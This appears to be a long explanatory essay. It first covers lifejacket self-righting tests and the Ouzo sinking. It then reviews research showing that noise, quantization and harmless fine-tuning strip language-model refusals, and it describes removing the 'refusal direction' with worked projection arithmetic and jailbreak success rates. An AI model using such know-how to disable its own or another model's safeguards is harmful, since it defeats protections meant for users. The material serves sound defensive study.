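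The newer version requires at least 12 people of different heights and weights, at least a third of them women. Each person starts face-down with the tester supporting their feet. They relax their arms and shoulders, then their legs, then their spine and neck, letting the head fall into the water as they breathe out. The tester releases the feet and times how long the mouth takes to clear the water. This is closer to Pask's procedure because the person starts limp, face-down and without momentum from a swimming stroke.

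The volunteers do the newer test six times in the lifejacket under trial and six times in a standard foam lifejacket, and the testers discard the fastest and slowest times. A lifejacket passes if it turns people at least as often as the standard one and its average time is no longer, though a later amendment allows it an extra second. An approved lifejacket may therefore fail to turn some of the volunteers, provided that the standard one fails at least as often.

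The IMO acknowledges the weakness Pask had identified. Its instructions specify good swimmers because other people can rarely relax in the water. Transport Canada doubts that good swimmers truly relax either, even those trained to. A 1969 paper summarised by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also found that a conscious person could not imitate unconsciousness in water, and recommended using a dummy.

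Pask had already acquired one, which he called *Sierra Sam*. The operators could set its joints limp or stiff, and springs in its neck imitated muscle tone. A sensor at the mouth recorded how often and for how long the face was under water. Enever's article implies it reached Newcastle in about 1955, but an earlier Newcastle University page by Enever, *The "Sierra Sam" Story*, says the company built it in 1960. Pask could drop it into seas too rough for a person, and he went out in small boats to film it although he got seasick very easily.

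A dummy never braces itself or gets tired, but it is a good substitute only if it floats as an unconscious person does. If its legs are too buoyant or its neck is too stiff, a bad lifejacket may pass the test. Transport Canada regarded a later design, RAMM, as the only reliable and robust dummy available in 2003, and noted that its makers had checked its floating position against humans'.

### The yacht Ouzo

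In the early hours of 21 August 2006, the ferry *Pride of Bilbao* either hit the yacht *Ouzo* south of the Isle of Wight or passed so close that its wash swamped or capsized the yacht. All three crew died. MAIB's *Sinking of sailing yacht Ouzo after encounter with ro-ro passenger ferry* (2007) notes that the men were wearing good sailing clothes and inflated lifejackets.

The lifejackets provided 150 N of lift, about four times as much as the Admiralty lifebelt. Brooks writes that the men could reasonably have expected to survive for at least 24 hours in the 18°C sea. But none of them wore a crotch strap, which runs between the legs and stops the lifejacket from riding up. The lifejackets slipped up their bodies until the men were hanging almost upright, and the men drowned once the cold had dulled their consciousness. The MAIB's *Flyer to the Leisure Industry* reports that one man lived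 much longer than the others, probably because he had fastened his lifejacket tightly. It concludes that crotch straps would have given the men significantly more time.

More time might still not have saved the crew. They had no means of raising the alarm, the ferry's watchkeeper did not realise that they were in distress, and the first body was found about a day and a half later. The cause of the lifejackets' failure is nevertheless fairly clear, and designers had recognised the importance of the remedy, a crotch strap, by 1811.

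Lunt, White and colleagues at the University of Portsmouth later measured the effect of the strap in *Wearing a crotch strap on a correctly fitted lifejacket improves lifejacket performance*. Ten volunteers stepped into a pool from one metre above the water in three models of 150 N lifejacket. The lifejackets consistently righted only seven of them, although all three models complied with an international standard. Among those seven, a tight strap increased the average body angle from vertical from 38 degrees to 45 degrees, the angle Macintosh and Pask had recommended. The strap also raised the mouth further out of the water.

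Lunt and colleagues then put a dummy in the water with a gauge in its head that measured how much water entered the airway. During half an hour in calm water, a strap made no measurable difference. In waves averaging about 45 cm, it doubled the time the dummy took to collect 1.54 litres of seawater, which the researchers treat as a fatal amount for a 70 kg person. The dummy does not breathe, so this does not predict how long someone would survive. The IMO's test takes place in still water, so it could easily miss the fault that contributed to the deaths on the *Ouzo*.

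### Lifejackets and suits that fail together

The IMO's volunteers wear only swimming costumes, but people who fall into cold seas may be wearing insulated suits. A suit keeps a person warm partly by holding air or foam around the body, which also floats. If much of it is around the back or legs, the lifejacket has more difficulty turning the wearer face up, as may have happened with the buoyancy suit in Pask's tests. In a practical trial at a meeting of experts in the Netherlands in 2002, most of the approved lifejackets would not right a person in an immersion suit.

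*Inherent Work Suit Buoyancy Distribution* (2014) reports a more controlled trial, in which six volunteers each tried three suits with three lifejackets. They failed to turn face-up in 11 of the 54 immersions, always while wearing one of the two lifejackets with built-in buoyancy. Those two lifejackets failed in eight of 12 immersions over a flotation suit and in three of 24 over ordinary oilskins. The lifejacket that relied entirely on inflation never failed. Six people are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the pattern is strong enough to justify testing suits and lifejackets together.

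Approval makes this difficult. In Transport Canada's example, a suit passes a test with another company's lifejacket, and that company then makes a small change to the lifejacket. The lifejacket still passes on its own, but the combination now fails, and it is unclear which company is responsible. Transport Canada's answer is a single standard for the suit and lifejacket together.

### Is self-righting worth requiring?

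Many buoyancy aids for sport are not self-righting. Their designers assume that the wearer will be conscious on entering the water, and accept less lift in exchange for freedom of movement. In his review for Transport Canada, Chris Brooks defends this choice, although he calls Pask the father of the modern lifejacket. He argues that people very rarely fall overboard unconscious, and doubts that an unconscious person in open water would survive until rescue even with the best equipment. He would keep the formal self-righting requirement for specialised lifejackets, such as those of fighter pilots. Other lifejackets would have to lift the mouth well clear of the water and be unstable face-down and stable face-up, but would not have to pass the righting test, which he considers unreliable.

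The strongest evidence for his view is how few people wear lifejackets. Only 11 or 12 per cent of the recreational boaters who drowned in Canada in the 1990s were wearing one. A comfortable buoyancy aid that people wear may well save more lives than a self-righting lifejacket that they leave in a locker. In 1973 the US Coast Guard introduced a standard for recreational devices with only 15.5 lb of lift, and boating deaths fell from about 20 per 100,000 registered boats in 1971 to under four by 1993, though safety education also contributed to that fall.

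But people who are conscious when they enter the water can later be impaired by cold. The crew of the *Ouzo* apparently drowned this way, and Frank Golden believed many wartime sailors did too. A buoyancy aid may be sensible for a kayaker whose friends can reach her in two minutes, but a poor choice for somebody sailing alone at night. The experts who met in 2002 disagreed about what to call the two kinds of device, and Transport Canada warns that unclear names can mislead people into buying one that is inadequate for where they plan to use it.

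## Language models after noise, rounding and retraining

Edgar Pask had to be anaesthetised to test what a lifejacket did for a helpless man. The equivalent experiment on a language model is easier, because researchers can copy the model, damage the copy and send both versions the same harmful requests. The safeguard has survived if the damaged copy still refuses, but if it answers fluently, the damage has removed the refusals without removing the model's ability to help with those requests.

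Researchers have damaged models by adding random noise to their internal signals, by rounding their numbers and by training them further on harmless text. Nobody adds noise to a working chatbot on purpose, but rounding and further training are routine. People usually do them to save memory or adapt the model to a job, without thinking about its refusals.

### Random noise

When a language model reads a request, each layer applies its weights, which are the same for every request, and passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next layer. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz added random numbers drawn from a bell curve to the activations of several open models, whose weights anybody can download. Although the random numbers had no connection with safety, harmful outputs rose by up to 27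 per cent, while the models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact.

The paper's summary does not specify whether the 27 per cent is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If a model had answered 20 per cent of harmful requests before the noise, a relative rise would take it to about 25 per cent and a rise in points to 47 per cent. The figure is also the largest rise the researchers saw, so a typical model did better. On either reading, the noise caused the dangerous kind of partial impairment, in which refusals weaken but reasoning stays mostly intact.

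*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports a different pattern in small models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Noise up to a base level had no visible effect. At twice that level, the versions trained to reason before answering refused more often, because they skipped their reasoning and opened with a one-line refusal. In one of them, six of 200 answers to safety prompts followed a harmful request. At eight times the base level, the refusals disappeared, but the models produced broken or off-topic text instead of harmful answers.

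Both results can be right, since the models and the amounts of noise differ. Noise is dangerous only if, at some level, a model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. The looped models seem to have had almost no such level.

### Rounding a weight to sixteen values

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's numbers so they can be stored with fewer bits. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each weight. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software takes a group of weights, often 64, and spaces 16 values evenly between the smallest and the largest.

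Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.12 to 0.18. The permitted values are 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04, a rounding error of −0.007. With eight bits, the 256 permitted values would be about 0.0012 apart, and no error could exceed 0.0006. The software must also store each group's scale and starting point, which adds half a bit per weight.

A four-bit copy uses about a quarter of the original's memory, so it can run on a laptop or a phone. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that someone other than the developer often makes the copy, with a single command, and usually checks only that the copy is still capable.

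The simplest way to round a model's weights is to take the nearest permitted value for each one. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output less. People who run models on their own computers often use the formats of the program llama.cpp. These have names such as Q4_K_M, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight.

### Whether quality scores reveal the damage

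Checking only capability would be reasonable if a copy that had lost its refusals also gave worse answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models of up to about seven billion weights. The quality scores measured how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference answers. One of the safety tests measured how often each copy refused plainly harmful requests.

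Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality had stayed within two points of the original's, or improved, while refusals had fallen by at least ten points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it by a fraction of a point on quality. These are six of the nine:

| Model and format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
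| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Rounding cannot make a model better informed, so an eight-point rise in its score must partly reflect something other than quality. Anyone who relied on that score would have approved the rounded copy. They could not have corrected the score with a formula either, because Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and found that every pair moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

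The results depended heavily on the format. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were on the list of nine, whereas none of the six Q5_K_M copies changed its refusal rate by more than three points. Language models did all the marking. A second model, from a different company, re-marked 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90 per cent of them. All nine copies stayed on the list after this check.

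Engineers most often check a rounded model by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word of ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to four bits. With one established method, perplexity rose only from 7.2 to 8.8, but the score on a benchmark of safety questions fell from 62.6 to 54.8 per cent. The base model had scored 50.3 per cent before any safety training, so rounding undid nearly two thirds of the improvement.

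Accuracy on 11 general tasks also fell in that test, from 68 to 63 per cent. Wee and colleagues then changed the rounding software to keep the copy close to the safety-trained model and push it away from the base model at the words where the two differ most. This brought the safety score back to 60.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but for Qwen2-7B it beat the best existing method by only 0.3 points.

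In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) sent 450 harmful medical requests to five models with seven or eight billion weights. Before any rounding, the refusal rates already ranged from 10 to 75 per cent. The two models that refused least had not been trained to follow instructions, but the other three still ranged from 37 to 75 per cent. No rounded copy differed from its original by nearly as much. Someone choosing a model for a clinic should therefore consider which model to use before considering whether it has been rounded.

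Rounding to eight bits barely changed the models' behaviour, but at four bits Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7 per cent of the requests instead of 37.3 per cent, although it had lost less accuracy on medical examination questions than most of the others. Twagirayezu and Mitra give this as a fall of 17.8 per cent, which is relative to the original refusal rate. They report a larger relative fall, of 28.3 per cent, for a model called Meditron, but it refused so few requests to begin with that its rate fell by only three percentage points.

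### Comparing rounding with random damage

Even an undamaged model does not refuse harmful prompts consistently. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The models refused between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts under some settings but complied with them under others. A tester who compares one answer from the original model with one from the altered copy may therefore mistake chance for damage.

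Kaya dealt with this by making every model always choose its most likely next word, so that the same weights gave the same reply, and by testing an eight-bit copy alongside the four-bit one. The eight-bit copies worded most of their replies differently from the originals, and the verdict changed between complying and refusing for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. These changes cancelled out, so only a net change in the compliance rate counts as evidence of harm.

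The tests used three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, each with three to four billion weights. In the forced-start test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply, and had to continue that reply. This resembles the moment in Pask's tests when a swimmer turned him face-down. In the free-start test, the model received one of 400 requests worded to get round its refusals and began the reply itself.

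The four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B did worse on the forced start. According to an automated judge, it continued into harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, against 18.0 per cent for the original. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand and estimated the increase at 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply, which the judge tended not to count as harmful.

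Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. On the free start, its four-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent of the requests, down from 45.0 per cent. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

The four-bit copy is *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding errors. To test whether any damage of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya built further copies with the errors reversed (*W* − *E*), halved, doubled, shuffled among neighbouring weights, or replaced by random numbers of the same overall size.

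| Damage to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effects of the random versions average close to zero, while the effect of the real errors grows roughly in proportion to their size. Neither reversed copy differs significantly from its original, but each differs clearly from the real four-bit copy. Kaya concludes that the direction of each change depends on the pattern of errors, not just their size.

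On average, the random errors did not weaken refusals, which counts against the idea that refusals are the first behavior a model loses when it is damaged. However, individual random versions changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a single instance of random damage may make a small model noticeably more or less likely to help with harm.

Capability checks would have missed at least one of these changes. Half-size errors barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's predictions of ordinary text but lowered its compliance rate by 5.8 points. The format that worsened the predictions most did not make Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply.

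Kaya's results also help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused more than 20 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy of that model showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied five points less often. The prompts differed, which may account for some of this. But if the result depends on the exact errors, two people can also see opposite effects when they make four-bit copies of one model by the same named method. Both audits found that Q4_K_M changes refusals little.

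Lower precision does not always reduce refusals. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which compression strengthened refusals in some cases, and in which moderate four-bit rounding sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness.

### Rounding the working memory

A model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to the current one, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These lists form the KV cache, the model's working memory. In a long conversation the cache can take up most of the memory used, so operators round it too, leaving the weights unchanged.

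In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the caches of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They took the harmful requests that each model refused at full precision and counted how many it complied with after rounding.

| Model | Bits per number in the cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% |
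| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 98.4% |

Qwen-2.5-7B was already failing at six bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1 per cent of its refusals at three bits and nearly all of them at two. A setting that is safe for every model would therefore have to use so many bits that it saved little memory.

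Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as silent, which is accurate for Mistral-7B. It lost about one refusal in seven while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Perplexity can also give a false alarm, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity rose to 31 at three bits although the model kept more than 98 per cent of its refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse would have been obvious to any operator. At six bits its perplexity was about 1,800 times higher than normal, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent. Because the model was so impaired, some of the replies that the automated classifier counted as compliance may have been nonsense.

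When rounded to two bits, a model called Yi-9B failed both open and closed. It lost 55 per cent of its refusals of harmful requests, and it refused 85 per cent of harmless ones, up from 2 per cent. It had apparently lost much of its ability to tell the two apart.

Rounding the cache to eight bits can be unsafe. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 0.2 per cent of its refusals under simulated eight-bit rounding with evenly spaced values. But it lost 7.1 and 30.3 per cent with two unevenly spaced eight-bit formats available in vLLM, a program companies use to serve models.

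Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to outliers. Each position in a key or value list is a channel, and a few channels carry much larger numbers than the rest. Suppose one channel ranges from −40 to 35 and another from −2 to 2. If they share a grid of 16 values, spaced 5 apart, everything in the smaller channel rounds to zero. If the model relies on that channel to recognise harm, rounding removes the information it needs. A separate grid for each channel would preserve it.

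The researchers measure how much separate grids help at the layer where rounding does most damage:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate grids ÷ refusals lost with a shared grid)

For Gemma-2-9B, separate grids prevented all of the loss at that layer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone to three bits with a shared grid removed 68.8 per cent of refusals. Separate grids reduced that loss by 54.5 per cent, so about 31 per cent of refusals would still be lost. In that model, the channels that matter for refusal seem to overlap with the outliers.

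The repair therefore differs from model to model. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at full precision cut its losses at four bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent and took 7 per cent more memory. Gemma-2-9B needed only finer grids, each shared by 64 channels, which cut its losses at two bits from 91.8 to 2.7 per cent. Mistral-7B spreads the relevant information over many layers, and finer grids only halved its losses. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, finer grids increased the losses. Finding the right repair takes about 35 minutes of computing per model, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

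This is also the best evidence on whether size protects a model. Mistral-Small-24B withstood four-bit rounding that harmed Mistral-7B, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost nearly everything at two bits, so size may delay the collapse without preventing it. The other researchers worked almost entirely with models of one to nine billion weights, and everyone who added noise or rounded numbers used open models. Outsiders cannot do either to a model that a company keeps on its own servers, so nobody has shown whether the most capable commercial models would behave the same way.

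### Retraining on harmless text

Companies often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when every example is harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on what models learn to say when they refuse.

The researchers sent 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests to two chat models and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1 per cent of replies to ordinary requests and more than 20 per cent of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers call such a stock reply an outlier mode, a narrow response with little connection to the user's request or to the rest of what the model has learned to say.

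If that is right, a model should learn a refusal much as it would learn any other fixed sentence. The researchers trained one model to answer every harmful request with the same refusal, and another to answer with the same unrelated sentence. Both learned this within about 100 training steps and did the same on harmful requests they had not seen. Training on either sentence pushed the weights about equally hard, and about eight times as hard as training on safe replies written for each request, which were closer to how the model already wrote.

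The main experiment compared how well the two kinds of safety training survive retraining. The researchers trained base models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests. One kind of training paired the harmful requests with fixed refusals, and the other paired them with tailored replies that explained why the request was harmful. The researchers then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless examples. An automated judge graded the models' answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

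| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers before harmless retraining | Harmful answers after it | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tailored replies | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Tailored replies | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
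| Llama-3-8B | Tailored replies | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

Training on safe replies in each model's own style left every model safer after harmless retraining, but the models were also safer before it. The amount of safety lost during retraining is a better test of whether the training lasts, and only Llama-3-8B's result clearly supports the theory. Mistral-7B lost about as much safety either way, and Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly more after training on the tailored replies. The wording of refusals is probably part of the explanation, and tailored replies do seem better to train on, but they do not make the safety training permanent.

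These safeguards were weak from the start, much weaker than a commercial developer would release. In another of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues began with a stronger one. They trained a chat version of Mistral-7B on pairs of better and worse answers until it gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in 1,000. After retraining on harmless data, it gave harmful answers to 75 per cent of requests. An excellent score at release therefore did not show how well the safeguard would withstand later training.

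The method of retraining may also matter. According to an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, models lose refusals when retraining changes the weights too abruptly, as it can with high learning rates and small batches of examples. If so, gentler retraining would preserve more of the refusals. The entry summarises research on several small models and GPT-4o. Its explanation is compatible with the outlier account, since abrupt changes could easily overwrite a narrow response.

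### A guard model that stopped making sense

A guard model may not offer protection when the main model loses its refusals, because companies fine-tune guard models too, and this can weaken them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues retrained three guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85 per cent to zero.

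The researchers tested only 20 harmful prompts, but the guard's drop from 17 refusals to none after retraining is too large to be chance. The retrained guard did not comply with any of the prompts either. All 20 of its outputs were ambiguous, which the researchers describe as off-topic and incoherent, so the guard had stopped working rather than started approving harmful requests.

The results for the other two guards are harder to interpret. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one prompt to three, and WildGuard's fell from seven to one. A working guard seems unlikely to catch only one harmful prompt in 20. The researchers searched the outputs for refusal keywords, but a guard normally gives a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of declining in a sentence, so they may have missed verdicts. Their larger test of WildGuard is more informative. Across four standard sets of harmful prompts, the share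 that succeeded rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues argue that specialisation makes guard models brittle. A model with one task may represent harm in only a few patterns of activation, which retraining then overwrites. In Granite Guardian, 77 per cent of the change in activations fell within the patterns that had separated harmful from harmless prompts, and afterwards the two groups were indistinguishable. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, because several internal measures dropped to exactly zero even though the retraining was mild, with fewer than 200 updates at a modest learning rate. Three models are also a small sample from which to draw a general rule.

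When the researchers penalised changes to those patterns during retraining, Granite Guardian kept 15 of its 17 refusals, and the success rate of harmful prompts against WildGuard fell to 3.6 per cent, lower than before any retraining.

Whether an incoherent guard is dangerous depends on the software that reads its output. If the software passes on only the requests that the guard clearly marks as safe, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule would require, it will block every request when the guard outputs nonsense. If it instead blocks only the requests clearly marked as unsafe, it will let them all through.

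### Why refusals are easy to lose

Qi and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). A model's choice of each token depends on the tokens before it. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens. Further into the reply, the model's token probabilities remain close to those of the base model. If a disturbance changes the opening, little remains to bring the reply back to a refusal, so the safeguard is not self-righting as a lifejacket can be.

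Several results fit the idea that refusal depends on how a reply opens. Qwen2.5-3B's four-bit copy became more harmful when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply. Llama-3.2-3B's change disappeared when Kaya supplied even a short opening, so that change depended on how the model began its reply. After cache rounding, every Qwen-2.5-7B reply differed from the original at the first token. The copies that lost most refusals in Kadadekar's study had also lost their standard opening phrases. Kadadekar used this loss to build a screening score, which flagged all ten suspect copies and cleared 23 of the 45 rounded ones. The score was tuned on those same copies, so it may do less well on others.

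Other results do not fit the explanation that safety training is merely too shallow. After cache rounding, Mistral-7B's replies began to differ from the originals anywhere from the first token to the thirty-first. The model's uncertainty about the first token did not distinguish Kadadekar's dangerous copies from the harmless ones. Shahani and colleagues found that deeper safety training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal partway through a reply, gave no extra protection against noise. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of training with fixed refusals. After harmless retraining, their three models gave harmful answers at rates of 76, 85 and 82 per cent with the deeper training, and 75, 87 and 80 per cent without it.

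A second explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model, so it could fail while the rest keeps working. Researchers at NC State propose that safety training teaches a model to make a simple choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that this requires only a few components. Earlier work had traced refusal largely to a single direction, a pattern in the activations that strengthens when a model is about to refuse.

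Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that rounding affects refusal disproportionately. In a model that finer rounding grids could not repair, rounding errors pushed along the refusal direction about eight times as strongly as in a model that finer grids could repair. They also estimate that the features behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model as a whole, but that figure depends on an assumption about how weak the refusal signal is.

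The refusal direction usually survives rounding. In every rounded copy that Kadadekar examined, it pointed almost exactly where it had before, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals, so an engineer who inspected only the direction would have passed some of the worst copies. Kaya found that rounding shifted activations along the direction as expected, but similar shifts occurred in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

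One possible reason is that recognising danger and refusing are separate abilities. Prosvirnin and colleagues examine the words a model is most likely to produce just before it starts to reply. They calculate how often a dangerous prompt brings up more words about risk and refusal than a harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary. A result of 0.5 means that the model does not distinguish the two. A damaged model may recognise the danger and refuse, recognise it and answer anyway, or fail to recognise it. A harmful answer looks the same in the last two cases, but the repair is different. A model that still recognises the danger needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal, but strengthening that link would not help a model that no longer recognises the danger.

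## Training refusal to survive partial failure

If refusal depends on a small part of a language model, developers could train the model to refuse in several different ways, so that if one fails, the others still work. Coalson and Hong (2026) propose a method for this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend. They argue that refusals in current models fail open, because disabling a single pattern inside the model is often enough to make it answer harmful requests.

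### Removing the refusal direction

The pattern in question is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers send a model some harmful and some harmless prompts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Each activation in Llama3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (6, 4) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction *r* is the difference between them, (4, 2). Adding *r* to the harmless average gives the harmful average, and in real models adding *r* does make them refuse harmless requests.

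Researchers remove the direction by projection, which subtracts the part of an activation *h* that lies along *r*:

*h* − (*h*·*r* ÷ *r*·*r*) × *r*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. For the harmful average, *h*·*r* is 6 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32, and *r*·*r* is 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20. Dividing gives 1.6, so the projection subtracts 1.6 × (4, 2) and leaves (−0.4, 0.8). For the harmless average, *h*·*r* is 12, so the projection subtracts 0.6 × (4, 2), which also leaves (−0.4, 0.8). The two averages are now identical, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them to decide whether to refuse.

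Coalson and Hong removed the direction from four chat models at every layer. The share of plain harmful requests that the models answered harmfully rose from at most 2.5 per cent to between 60 and 92 per cent. They also tried six ways of disguising a request to get round refusals, and all six weakened the direction's activation, by up to 83 per cent.

The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. *RAS* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) calculates the direction in the same way but does not assume that it isolates refusal, since the same difference could also reflect the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Removing the direction might therefore stop a model from recognizing harmful requests as well as from refusing them.

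*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces refusal's heavy dependence on one direction, in a small model called OLMo 2, to the first words of the refusals used in training. Because so many of these refusals begin alike, they push the activations in much the same direction. Training on more varied openings spread the effect over more directions, and removing a single direction then tended to weaken refusal less. The paper nevertheless considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

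Not every model fails this way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the same kind of test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Removing the direction reversed only 4 per cent of refusals. A version of the direction calculated from the model's reasoning removed 88 per cent of them, but only by making the output incoherent. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models and acknowledge that refusal may work differently in them, so their claim is better supported for older chat models than for current ones.

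Ordinary models may also have some unused redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which 1 per cent of a model's weights to edit. The two sets of weights overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet editing either set made the model refuse. Refusal can therefore come from many places in a network, though a finished model may still rely on only one of them.

### The training loop

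Coalson and Hong start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and repeat three steps, normally ten times:

1. They find a direction that refusal currently depends on. An algorithm starts from the difference between the averages and adjusts it until adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The algorithm rejects any direction that is merely a combination of earlier ones.
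2. They remove this direction and all the earlier ones from every layer while the model reads and answers harmful prompts.
3. They train the model to refuse those prompts anyway. Since the earlier directions are unavailable, it has to develop another way of refusing.

In the example with two numbers, removing (4, 2) leaves only one line along which harmful and harmless prompts could still differ. With 4,096 numbers, they could still differ along many more.

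A model could pass the third step by refusing everything. Each round therefore includes harmless prompts, with no directions removed, and penalises the model for drifting from the original model's predictions of each next word. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two errors:

total error = failure to refuse harmful prompts + λ × drift on harmless prompts

λ sets the weight given to the harmless prompts. When Coalson and Hong set it to zero for Gemma2-2B, the model complied with only 40.8 per cent of harmless requests. At λ = 2 it complied with 94.5 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. They chose λ = 1 for the main experiment.

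The training set had 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 4,500 were ordinary instructions and 200 only sounded dangerous, like a programmer asking how to kill a process. The original model wrote nearly all the example replies, which kept the training from also teaching it another model's style.

### Attack success and needless refusals

The main experiment covered five models with 2 to 14 billion weights: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Coalson and Hong attacked each one with the six methods of disguising requests and used an automated judge to classify the answers as harmful or not.

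They compared their method with four others. Recovery training teaches a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start. CAT and LAT train it to withstand deliberately chosen disturbances, CAT in the numbers that represent the words of the prompt and LAT in later activations. DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random places in the network and trains the model to refuse without it. These are the averages over the five models:

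| Extra training | Attacks that succeeded | Compliance with ordinary harmless requests | Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Recovery training | 11.1% | 96.8% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 94.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
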